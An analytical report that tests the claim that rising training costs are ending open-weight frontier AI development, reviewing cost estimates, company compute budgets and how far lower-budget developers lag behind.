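# Whether rising training costs are ending open development of frontier AI

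## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

The closing-window claim is that rising training costs will soon end the open development of frontier AI models, perhaps for good. A frontier model is one at or very near the highest general capability publicly available at a given date. Developing such a model openly means publishing it so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep their best models on servers and sell access.

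The sharpest wording of the claim is in Reflection AI's announcement *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (October 9, 2025). Reflection is an American start-up founded in 2024 by Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind. The company wrote that closed labs held the frontier, and that if this continued, "a handful of entities will control the capital, compute, and talent" needed to build AI. (Compute means computing power.) The result would be a "runaway dynamic" that locks everyone else out. Reflection saw "a narrow window to change this trajectory". Its closing appeal to prospective staff went much further, saying that a window for building open frontier models exists today, "but it is closing and this may be the last".

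The announcement contains no argument for calling the window the last one, rather than a narrow one that might open again later. It also contains no figure for what frontier training costs.

Reflection also had a financial interest in the idea. In the same announcement, it disclosed that it had raised $2 billion from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter that profiled the company, puts its two earlier rounds at $130 million combined, and found no mention of openness when the investor Lightspeed announced its stake in March 2025. At that point, Reflection planned to build software that writes code on its own. Antonoglou told the newsletter that the team changed course because Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed and the West lacked an open model strong enough to build on. So only months after taking up open models, Reflection was telling investors and recruits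 that the chance to build them might not return. It could still be right, but its claim needs independent evidence.

A year later, on October 16, 2026, Reflection published a model called Beam, one day after Meta released a larger one, Muse Spark Open (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The forecasting company FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among downloadable models on one widely used index, and estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month on rented compute.

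Others have voiced similar worries but do not all blame the same thing. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, warned of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only with the permission of a few private companies. He agrees that the sums have become enormous, but he blames people's choices. The day before the essay appeared, he told a meeting of researchers in San Francisco that the frontier "will not close on its own" and that it closes through a series of decisions by people like them (Heath, 2026, *The AI frontier is closing*). His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because particular engineers kept its protocols open when telecom and computing companies had every incentive to own them. His view is more hopeful than Reflection's, because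 people could presumably decide to reopen the frontier. Konwinski has a stake too, since he is spending $100 million of his own money on open research (Heath, 2026, *The fight to keep AI research in the open*).

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicts in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that more and more companies will release small models for others to customise, while fewer and fewer will be willing to release "fully open, near-frontier models". (A near-frontier model matches what the frontier could do some months earlier.) His reasons are mostly economic. By July 2026, however, he saw a more immediate danger. In *6 months to live for open models*, he feared that the White House would ban or indefinitely delay open models above a certain capability. He also remarked briefly that access to building models had not dropped off as the required investment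 rose, and added "(yet)". Washington debated a ban that summer and declined it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), but the episode shows that open development could end for reasons unrelated to cost.

Two bloggers come closer to Reflection's pessimism. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that open releases do not pay for themselves and result from temporary circumstances, such as overinvestment in AI and the prestige of openness. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Martin Alderson pointed to stricter licences and to models that Alibaba and Meta had stopped publishing. Meta has since released Muse Spark Open, so part of his evidence is out of date.

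### Training, compute and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights represent the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training sets the weights. The model produces an output, and the training program measures how far it falls short and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. The training process repeats these steps an immense number of times. In the first stage, the model mostly learns to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a grade for each one.

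All of this takes specialised chips running for weeks or months. Marshall reported that Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. That comes to about seven million chip-hours for one stage in training a model that is not among the leaders. The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, is only part of the computing needed to develop models. The wider term, research compute, covers the experiments beforehand, the generation of artificial training data, and the models that are never released.

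Developers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, tests whether a model can get work done by typing commands into a computer. Beam scored 80.1, behind three Chinese open models, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026): DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6), Kimi K3 (88.3) and GLM-5.2 (81.0). Small differences deserve little weight. GLM-5.2's score on the same test is 77.9 in *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the developer IFM's documentation for its own model, probably because the testers ran it differently. Partly for this reason, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can use such a scale to measure the lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an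 open one reaching it.

"Open" can mean either open-weight or fully open. With a closed model, outsiders can only send requests to a service that the developer or its partners run. With an open-weight model, they can download the weights, run the model without anyone's permission, and train it further, though they may need powerful hardware. Beam has 501 billion weights, which would fill about a terabyte at two bytes each, and IFM's somewhat smaller model needs a server with eight data-centre chips. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so others can reproduce it, find out why it behaves as it does, or build a better one by changing the recipe.

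The phrase "open source" blurs this distinction. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires an open-source AI system to include its code, parameters and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It accepts a complete description of the data if the developer cannot share the data itself. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition in August 2026, none supplied the data recipe. Fully open models are rare. They include the OLMo series from the American non-profit Ai2, and IFM has promised the data and training code for its K2-Horizon. Beam is not fully open because Reflection withheld its complete training data and pipeline, as Turing Post noted.

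Lambert predicts that ever fewer companies will produce fully open models near the frontier. Reflection also uses the word "open", but it set out to publish weights. Lambert's prediction could come true while companies went on publishing weights as before.

The forecasts concern only future releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, in discussing the risks, that developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. If developers stop releasing open frontier models, people will keep the open models they have already downloaded, but they will not get newer ones, and the old ones soon become outdated.

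### Five premises

Reflection did not set its argument out in steps. To get from rising costs to a last window, it needs something like these five premises:

1. **The cost of frontier development is rising fast.** The cost in question is that of reaching the frontier of the day. The cost of matching a fixed level of capability, say that of last year's best model, can fall at the same time.
2. **Poorer developers cannot make up the difference by efficiency or imitation.** Efficiency here means getting more capability out of each unit of compute. Imitation includes distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
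3. **Those who can pay will not release the result.** They will keep their best models closed, because they can sell access or for some other reason.
4. **No other funder will step in.** This covers governments, philanthropists and groups of companies that might share the bill.
5. **Ground once lost cannot be regained.** A developer or a community that drops out of frontier work will be unable to return, even if money turns up later.

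The first two premises together imply that developers on small budgets fall behind. Open frontier models could still survive if a rich company gave one away or a government paid for one. Premises 3 and 4 rule out those two possibilities. Both are hard to satisfy, because each requires that nobody do a certain thing, and a single exception makes it false for as long as the exception lasts. Premise 5 makes the loss permanent rather than temporary, and the words "may be the last" depend entirely on it.

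People who sound alike on this subject often accept different premises. Konwinski and Lambert both accept the first, and neither's position depends on the fifth. Konwinski is campaigning to make the fourth false through a "research commons" with public and private funding, though he concedes that it would not match the largest labs' budgets. Lambert accepts the third for most companies but rejects the fourth, because he expects companies that depend on open models to end up paying for them jointly. On the second, he wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he was surprised closed models had not pulled further ahead, given their advantage in compute.

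Someone can find each of the five premises plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true and the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The premises are probably not independent, because very steep costs would make secrecy more attractive and a comeback harder, and that would raise the figure.

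### What "closing" can mean

People who argue about whether open development is ending often mean different things by "ending". The most literal meaning is that open models stop being made, but little evidence so far points that way. Since 2023, the numbers of open-weight models and of organisations making them have both grown faster than their closed equivalents, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

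On a second reading, open models keep coming but fall further and further behind closed ones. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) instead describes a lag that stays about the same length for years, in which every few months a new open model sets off talk that the gap has nearly gone, and then the closed labs move ahead again. Whether a steady lag counts as keeping the frontier open depends on how much a delay of that length matters, and it may matter more as progress speeds up.

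On the third reading, open models survive and even flourish, but only as small or specialised models, while all the large general ones are closed. This is roughly Lambert's forecast. Not everyone would see it as a loss if smaller models took over most of the work. A letter supporting open weights that Microsoft (2026) published in August recommends reserving frontier-scale capability for frontier problems and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. Open models could fill both roles, but on the third reading they fill only the second.

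Evidence about one reading of the claim is easily used for another, as Alibaba's position at the end of 2025 shows. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, the Chinese company's Qwen family had become the most downloaded in the world and included a very good open-weight model at practically every size up to 235 billion parameters. Those releases and downloads suggest that open development was thriving, which is a fair point against the first reading. But Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed. The third reading predicts this combination of many smaller open models and a closed one at the top, so the same facts lend it some support. They don't settle the second reading, which would require knowing when a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model then available, from Alibaba or anyone else, and whether the interval between the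 two was growing.

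## How fast the cost of frontier development is rising

Frontier AI companies rarely disclose what their models cost to train, so most public figures are outsiders' estimates. These estimates leave little doubt that costs are rising, but they differ on how fast. The most commonly quoted figure, the cost of the final training run, is only a small part of the total cost of developing a model.

### Estimating the cost of one run

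To estimate what a final training run cost, researchers first need to know how much arithmetic it involved. They count this in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers). If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of text it trained on, researchers can use a rule of thumb of about six operations for each weight the model uses on each fragment of text. Otherwise, they have to estimate the total from the number of chips and how long the chips ran.

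Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, turn FLOP into dollars with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the part in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the FLOP by it gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the hourly rent for a chip gives the cost.

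Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. To estimate the cost, Denain and Wu use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At the midpoints, 25 percent and $2.25, the run takes about 4.5 million chip-hours and costs about $10 million. The estimate ranges from $5 million under the most favourable assumptions to $22 million under the least favourable, so the formula gives little more than the order of magnitude.

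The $10 million excludes earlier experiments, failed runs, researchers' pay and data. It probably also understates the cost of the run itself. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently because the model spends most of its time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20 percent at this stage. R1 was a small project by the standards of late 2026. Reflection's Beam used about seven million chip-hours, on much faster chips, for reinforcement learning alone.

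### The billion-dollar forecast

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough history of training costs, though it is now two years old. It estimates costs for up to 45 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released, and finds that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

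The main method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* calculates the cost of a training run as the value the hardware loses during the run plus the electricity. The paper adds up the price of the chips, servers and networking and assumes that all of it loses about 28 percent of its value a year as better chips appear. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. A newcomer that must build its own cluster has to raise the larger sum before it can start, while a company that can rent chips, or has other uses for them afterwards, faces something like the smaller one.

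Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the training runs using cloud rental prices for the same chips. These estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single cost estimate.

Counting experiments and staff, hardware made up an estimated 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing GPT-4 and three other models. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent, when company shares are included as pay, and energy only 2 to 6 percent. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost of frontier models, though it can still hold a project back if the developer can't get enough of it in one place.

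Extending the trend from GPT-4's $40 million, the study forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, now a few weeks away. The largest run for which Epoch AI has published a cost is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million, and it got the same cost from rental prices as from depreciation plus power. The chip-hour estimate is much less certain than the agreement between those two methods suggests, because it relies on vague public statements by xAI and a guess at how much the company scaled up from Grok 3.

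Grok 4 cost somewhat more than the forecast for its release date. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would have reached only about $310 million by then. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, shows the record cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's. Judged only by published estimates, the forecast now looks about twice too high.

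The first billion-dollar training run is probably closer than the public record suggests, because Epoch has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. An unofficial estimate that appeared with *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, gives about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Grok 4's total, for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. It is based on the calculation that a company with 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, could do 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in three months, which would take about 440 million chip-hours. At the rental prices Epoch used for Grok 4, that would cost between $830 million and $960 million. None of this is confirmed, but it suggests that the first billion-dollar run has either happened without an announcement or is very near.

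A much steeper forecast has fared worse. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected training runs costing $10 billion and then $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model*. A $10 billion run seems unlikely so far, since Anthropic's accounts show that it spent less than that on all its computing in the first half of 2026. One reason may be that OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed people in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch, who believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. After that, developers had less reason to keep expanding the first stage of training.

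### Why recent estimates are higher

Epoch AI's current figures show faster growth than the 2024 study's. *Trends in AI*, which Epoch updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. At those rates, training costs should rise about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49), which is close to Epoch's own figure of 3.5 times.

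Most of the difference between 3.5 and 2.4 probably comes from which models and years go into the trend. Cottier and colleagues covered models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, included image generators and game-playing programs, and counted the top ten models at any time. Epoch's compute trend covers only language models since 2020 and counts only the top five. The growth rate found by Cottier and colleagues also rose to about 3 times a year when they left out models that used Google's TPU chips, whose cost is hard to estimate. Epoch AI still gives 2.4 as the trend for large models of all kinds.

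For a developer deciding whether to enter the race for the best language model, 3.5 is the more relevant number, and it compounds quickly. Suppose that a company has enough money for ten frontier runs today. After two years, each run costs 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12 times as much, and the same sum pays for about four fifths of one. At 2.4 times a year, it would still pay for nearly two. But this only buys time: the budget for ten runs shrinks to a budget for one after 22 months at the faster rate and after 32 months at the slower. (It would buy a model as good as today's best far more cheaply by then, but such a model would no longer be at the frontier.)

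Both rates could turn out too high for the next few years. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another unofficial analysis, projects that the largest training run will grow from 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2×10²⁸ in 2028. That is a factor of 15 in two years, or a little under 4 a year instead of 5. If chips kept improving at their recent pace, the cost would grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

A company that rents chips, though, may not benefit from better ones straight away. Epoch's figure of 1.49 measures performance per dollar for buyers of new chips, which hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over. Rental prices also depend on demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI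 as the most likely cause. The same training run could therefore become more expensive for anyone renting in 2026, even as new chips offered more performance per dollar.

### The cost beyond the final run

The costs discussed so far are only for the final training run. A company that wants to compete must also pay for all the research compute it uses to work out what to train.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending goes on the final runs. Epoch had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including some $500 million on final runs, but that covered only one company in one year. In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP for each model, convert it to dollars with the formula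 above and compare the total with the company's spending. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it.

They found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

These percentages are imprecise. Denain and Wu recalculated the Chinese totals 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts, and the results varied widely. The biggest uncertainty is MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That share is a lower bound, because the research spending they divide by still includes spending on Hailuo.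 So MiniMax may not differ from the other two.

Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, but a separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts the spending at $142 million for the last nine months of that year alone. Both figures can be right only if they count different things. If the total for the year was higher than $141 million, the final runs' share was even smaller.

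Despite all this, the main finding seems to hold. On the central estimates, all three companies spent less than a quarter of the money on final runs. Even if MiniMax's true share were double its central estimate, it would still be less than half. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. The three shares imply between 4 and 10 times, although they cover all of a company's research, including work that led to no model.

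These are shares of spending, not computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run, with more waiting, debugging and crashed jobs, so research outside the final run probably takes a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the relevant measure for determining who can afford to compete.

The table below compares company budgets. Figures for research compute are not comparable with figures for all compute, which include serving customers, something a developer mostly does when someone is paying. OpenAI's 2024 figure and the two Chinese companies' figures come from Denain and Wu. OpenAI's 2025 total comes from press reports that Epoch cited in May. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides that total roughly in half between research and customers, and also gives OpenAI's plan for 2026. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from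 the same Epoch AI breakdown as MiniMax's, its half-year figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its latest quarter from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Company and period | Research compute | All compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $16 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | – | about $50 billion |
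| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $8.95 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | – | nearly $10 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | – |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | – |

OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, even though the Chinese figures are from a slightly later period. Z.ai's figure is incomplete because it includes the computing the company bought from others for research but not its own machines.

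Anthropic's latest quarter cannot go into that comparison because nobody outside the company knows how much of the nearly $10 billion it spent went on research. Tom's Hardware estimated the share at two thirds or more in the first half of the year, though this includes Anthropic's own staff using its models. The share may have dropped since, as the company had to buy $5 billion of extra short-term capacity to keep up with customer demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Even if only half of the quarter's spending went on research, that would match what OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024.

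FutureSearch estimates that Reflection spends about $150 million a month on rented chips. At that rate, its total compute spending would be $450 million a quarter, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's.

The budgets also fit reasonably well with the estimates of individual runs. If the largest final runs now cost about $1 billion, and final runs still take a tenth of research compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, then a frontier developer should be spending about $10 billion a year on research compute, ten times the headline cost of a run. Anthropic's $5.9 billion for half a year is close to that, so $10 billion seems a fair estimate for a frontier company in 2026. A company may not need to spend that much to reach the frontier, though. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn from the leaders and skip some of the experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget.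 The share is larger at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but barely larger at Z.ai, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Research budgets may be growing more slowly than the cost of final runs. If OpenAI again spends half its budget on research, research will get about $25 billion of the $50 billion planned for 2026. That is five times as much as in 2024, or growth of 2.2 times a year. Total spending has grown faster, about 3 times a year at OpenAI and 4 times at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, as a growing share goes to serving customers. Growth in total spending therefore overstates the growth in what a newcomer must spend to develop a model.

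Developers pay for staff as well as compute. According to Epoch's breakdown, staff and other costs made up $2.9 billion, or 30 percent, of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in expenses for 2025. Staff alone accounted for 23 percent of Z.ai's expenses in the first half of that year.

### What could slow the growth

Training costs cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for very long. At that rate, a $1 billion training run becomes a $150 billion run in four years. Whether a slowdown would help open developers depends on what causes it.

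One limit is how long a training run can usefully last. Chips and training methods improve during a run, so beyond a certain length a developer would finish with a stronger model by starting later with better ones. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months. Frontier runs have been getting longer by 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, costs would rise 2.5 times a year (3.5 ÷ 1.4). But developers can use more chips at once instead, and costs would then rise as before. They would also need a larger cluster, which is harder for a small company to obtain than a few more months on the one it has.

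The supply of chips is a firmer limit. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute has been growing roughly fourfold a year and the world's about threefold, so their share has been rising. In a simple case from Epoch's May analysis, two companies that start with 20 percent would, at those rates, have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Beyond that, they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

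Chip production already shows some strain. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter now grows 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit). By its count, memory now accounts for 63 percent of an AI chip's component cost, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

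A chip shortage would slow the growth of the largest training runs, but it would do little to help developers with less money. Scarcity raises chip prices, and the companies that ordered early get the chips. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays considerably more for what it needs at short notice. A start-up that can't commit that far ahead would have to compete for what is left.

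AI companies might run out of money before they run out of chips. They must order computing capacity long before they know what their revenue will be, and Amodei warns that if a company's growth arrives a year later than forecast, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). In his example, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks*, no hedge could save a company from bankruptcy if it ordered $1 trillion of compute and earned only $800 billion.

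Lenders do not seem very worried yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion, buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, with the lease payments going to the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5 percent on the remaining $4.5 billion, which lacks that support and is repaid last. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the bottleneck for AI compute in the near term.

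That seems right for Anthropic as long as its revenue keeps growing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, and had signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, and Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it isn't about to run out of money. Its ability to make the later payments depends on growth that isn't guaranteed. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch AI considers it natural to expect that revenue growth of 3 or 4 times a year will eventually fall to 2 times, then to 50 percent and lower. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres also have less money to spare than they did. In June, Epoch expected that in the third quarter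 the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses generate.

If investors lost confidence, the cost of the largest runs would probably stop rising for a while, but smaller developers might well suffer first. Z.ai, for example, spent $312 million and took in $27 million in the first half of 2025.

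## Whether developers with smaller budgets can keep up

The rising cost of frontier models shuts out poorer developers less than it seems to, because the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability falls every year. A developer that can't afford to match today's best model will be able to afford it later. This is the critics' main objection to the closing-window claim. The strength of the objection depends on how long the delay is and whether it is growing.

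### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Training gets cheaper for two reasons. Chips improve, so the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.49 a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. Training efficiency also rises, meaning that developers need less computation for the same result, because they find better methods and better data.

The cost of training a program to classify photographs from a standard collection with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The cost of reaching a given level of performance has also fallen for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

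The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, combined the two trends in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). It projected that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a model that costs $1 billion to train today for $1 million at the end of 2031. Most of the projected fall comes from training efficiency, which CNAS assumed would double every eight or nine months.

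Nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. The usual method is to compare how much compute successive models used to reach the same level. But few developers disclose their compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each estimate relies on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the researcher Anson Ho, collects the estimates. Most of the central figures are between 3 and 20 times a year, and the error bars run from 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50, though Ho warns that this guess could easily change.

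Some published figures look more consistent than this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), and argues that the similar numbers describe quite different things. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, used the prices people pay to run models rather than the compute used to train them.

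The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached, which is what matters to a follower, and finds that it halves every two months. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, produce most of this result. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them looked far more efficient by comparison. The objection seems right as a criticism of 60× as a general rate, though followers do benefit when a leader uses compute inefficiently.

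People sometimes cite the price of using a model in this argument, rather than the cost of training one. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model released in January 2025 that could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer one could do the same for a few hundredths of a cent. Gundlach and colleagues put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year.

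The price of using a model drops when chips improve, when a developer fits the same ability into a smaller model, and when competition squeezes sellers' margins. This matters a lot to customers, and also to anyone training a model through reinforcement learning, because lower running costs make each attempt cheaper. But a 13-fold fall in what customers pay does not mean that the cost of developing an equivalent model fell 13-fold. Using the fall in price as a measure of the smaller fall in development cost would make it look much too easy for developers with smaller budgets to keep up.

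### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper chips and more efficient training. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can do it. The performance effect is that a given investment in training compute buys more performance, for the richest developers as well as everyone else.

They illustrate this with three developers who all want a new ability X: a very large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can afford it. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. But by then the large investor has moved on to abilities the other two can't reach. So the critics are right that capabilities spread, but that alone doesn't bring the followers any closer to the frontier.

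Developers with smaller budgets can still catch up on tasks that have a performance ceiling, because further improvement is worth little once the leader reaches it. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Much office work may have a similar ceiling. But in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal, even near the top.

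This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns about improvements at once, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions, and the first two changes favour the leader. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others. They also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Some, such as Google and Amazon, design their own chips and probably pay less for computing than their customers do. The third change favours followers, since they can download open weights or steal closed ones.

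### A simple model of the lag

A few lines of algebra give a rough estimate of how far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer. The model below is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that each year the cost of reaching the frontier grows by a factor of g and the cost of matching any fixed capability falls by a factor of h. A follower always spends a fraction r of what the leader spends. Imitation divides the follower's cost of matching a capability by d, so d = 1 means imitation doesn't help.

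Say the leader builds a frontier model today for a cost of C. After L years, matching it costs C ÷ h^L. By then the leader is spending C × g^L, and the follower's money is worth r × d × C × g^L. The follower can match the old model as soon as the two amounts are equal:

r × d × C × g^L = C ÷ h^L

C appears on both sides and cancels. Solving for L gives the lag in years:

L = ln(1/(rd)) ÷ ln(gh)

Epoch AI's figure for g is 3.5. If training efficiency triples each year, which is a cautious estimate, and better chips multiply that gain by 1.49, h is about 4.5. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget and no help from imitation is then about 10 months behind (ln(10) ÷ ln(3.5 × 4.5) = 0.84 years). If imitation makes the follower's money go four times as far, the lag is about 4 months.

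| Follower's budget, as a share of the leader's | Lag if d = 1 | Lag if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 months | 4 months |
| One thirtieth | 15 months | 9 months |
| One tenth at first, then flat for two years | 21 months | 15 months |

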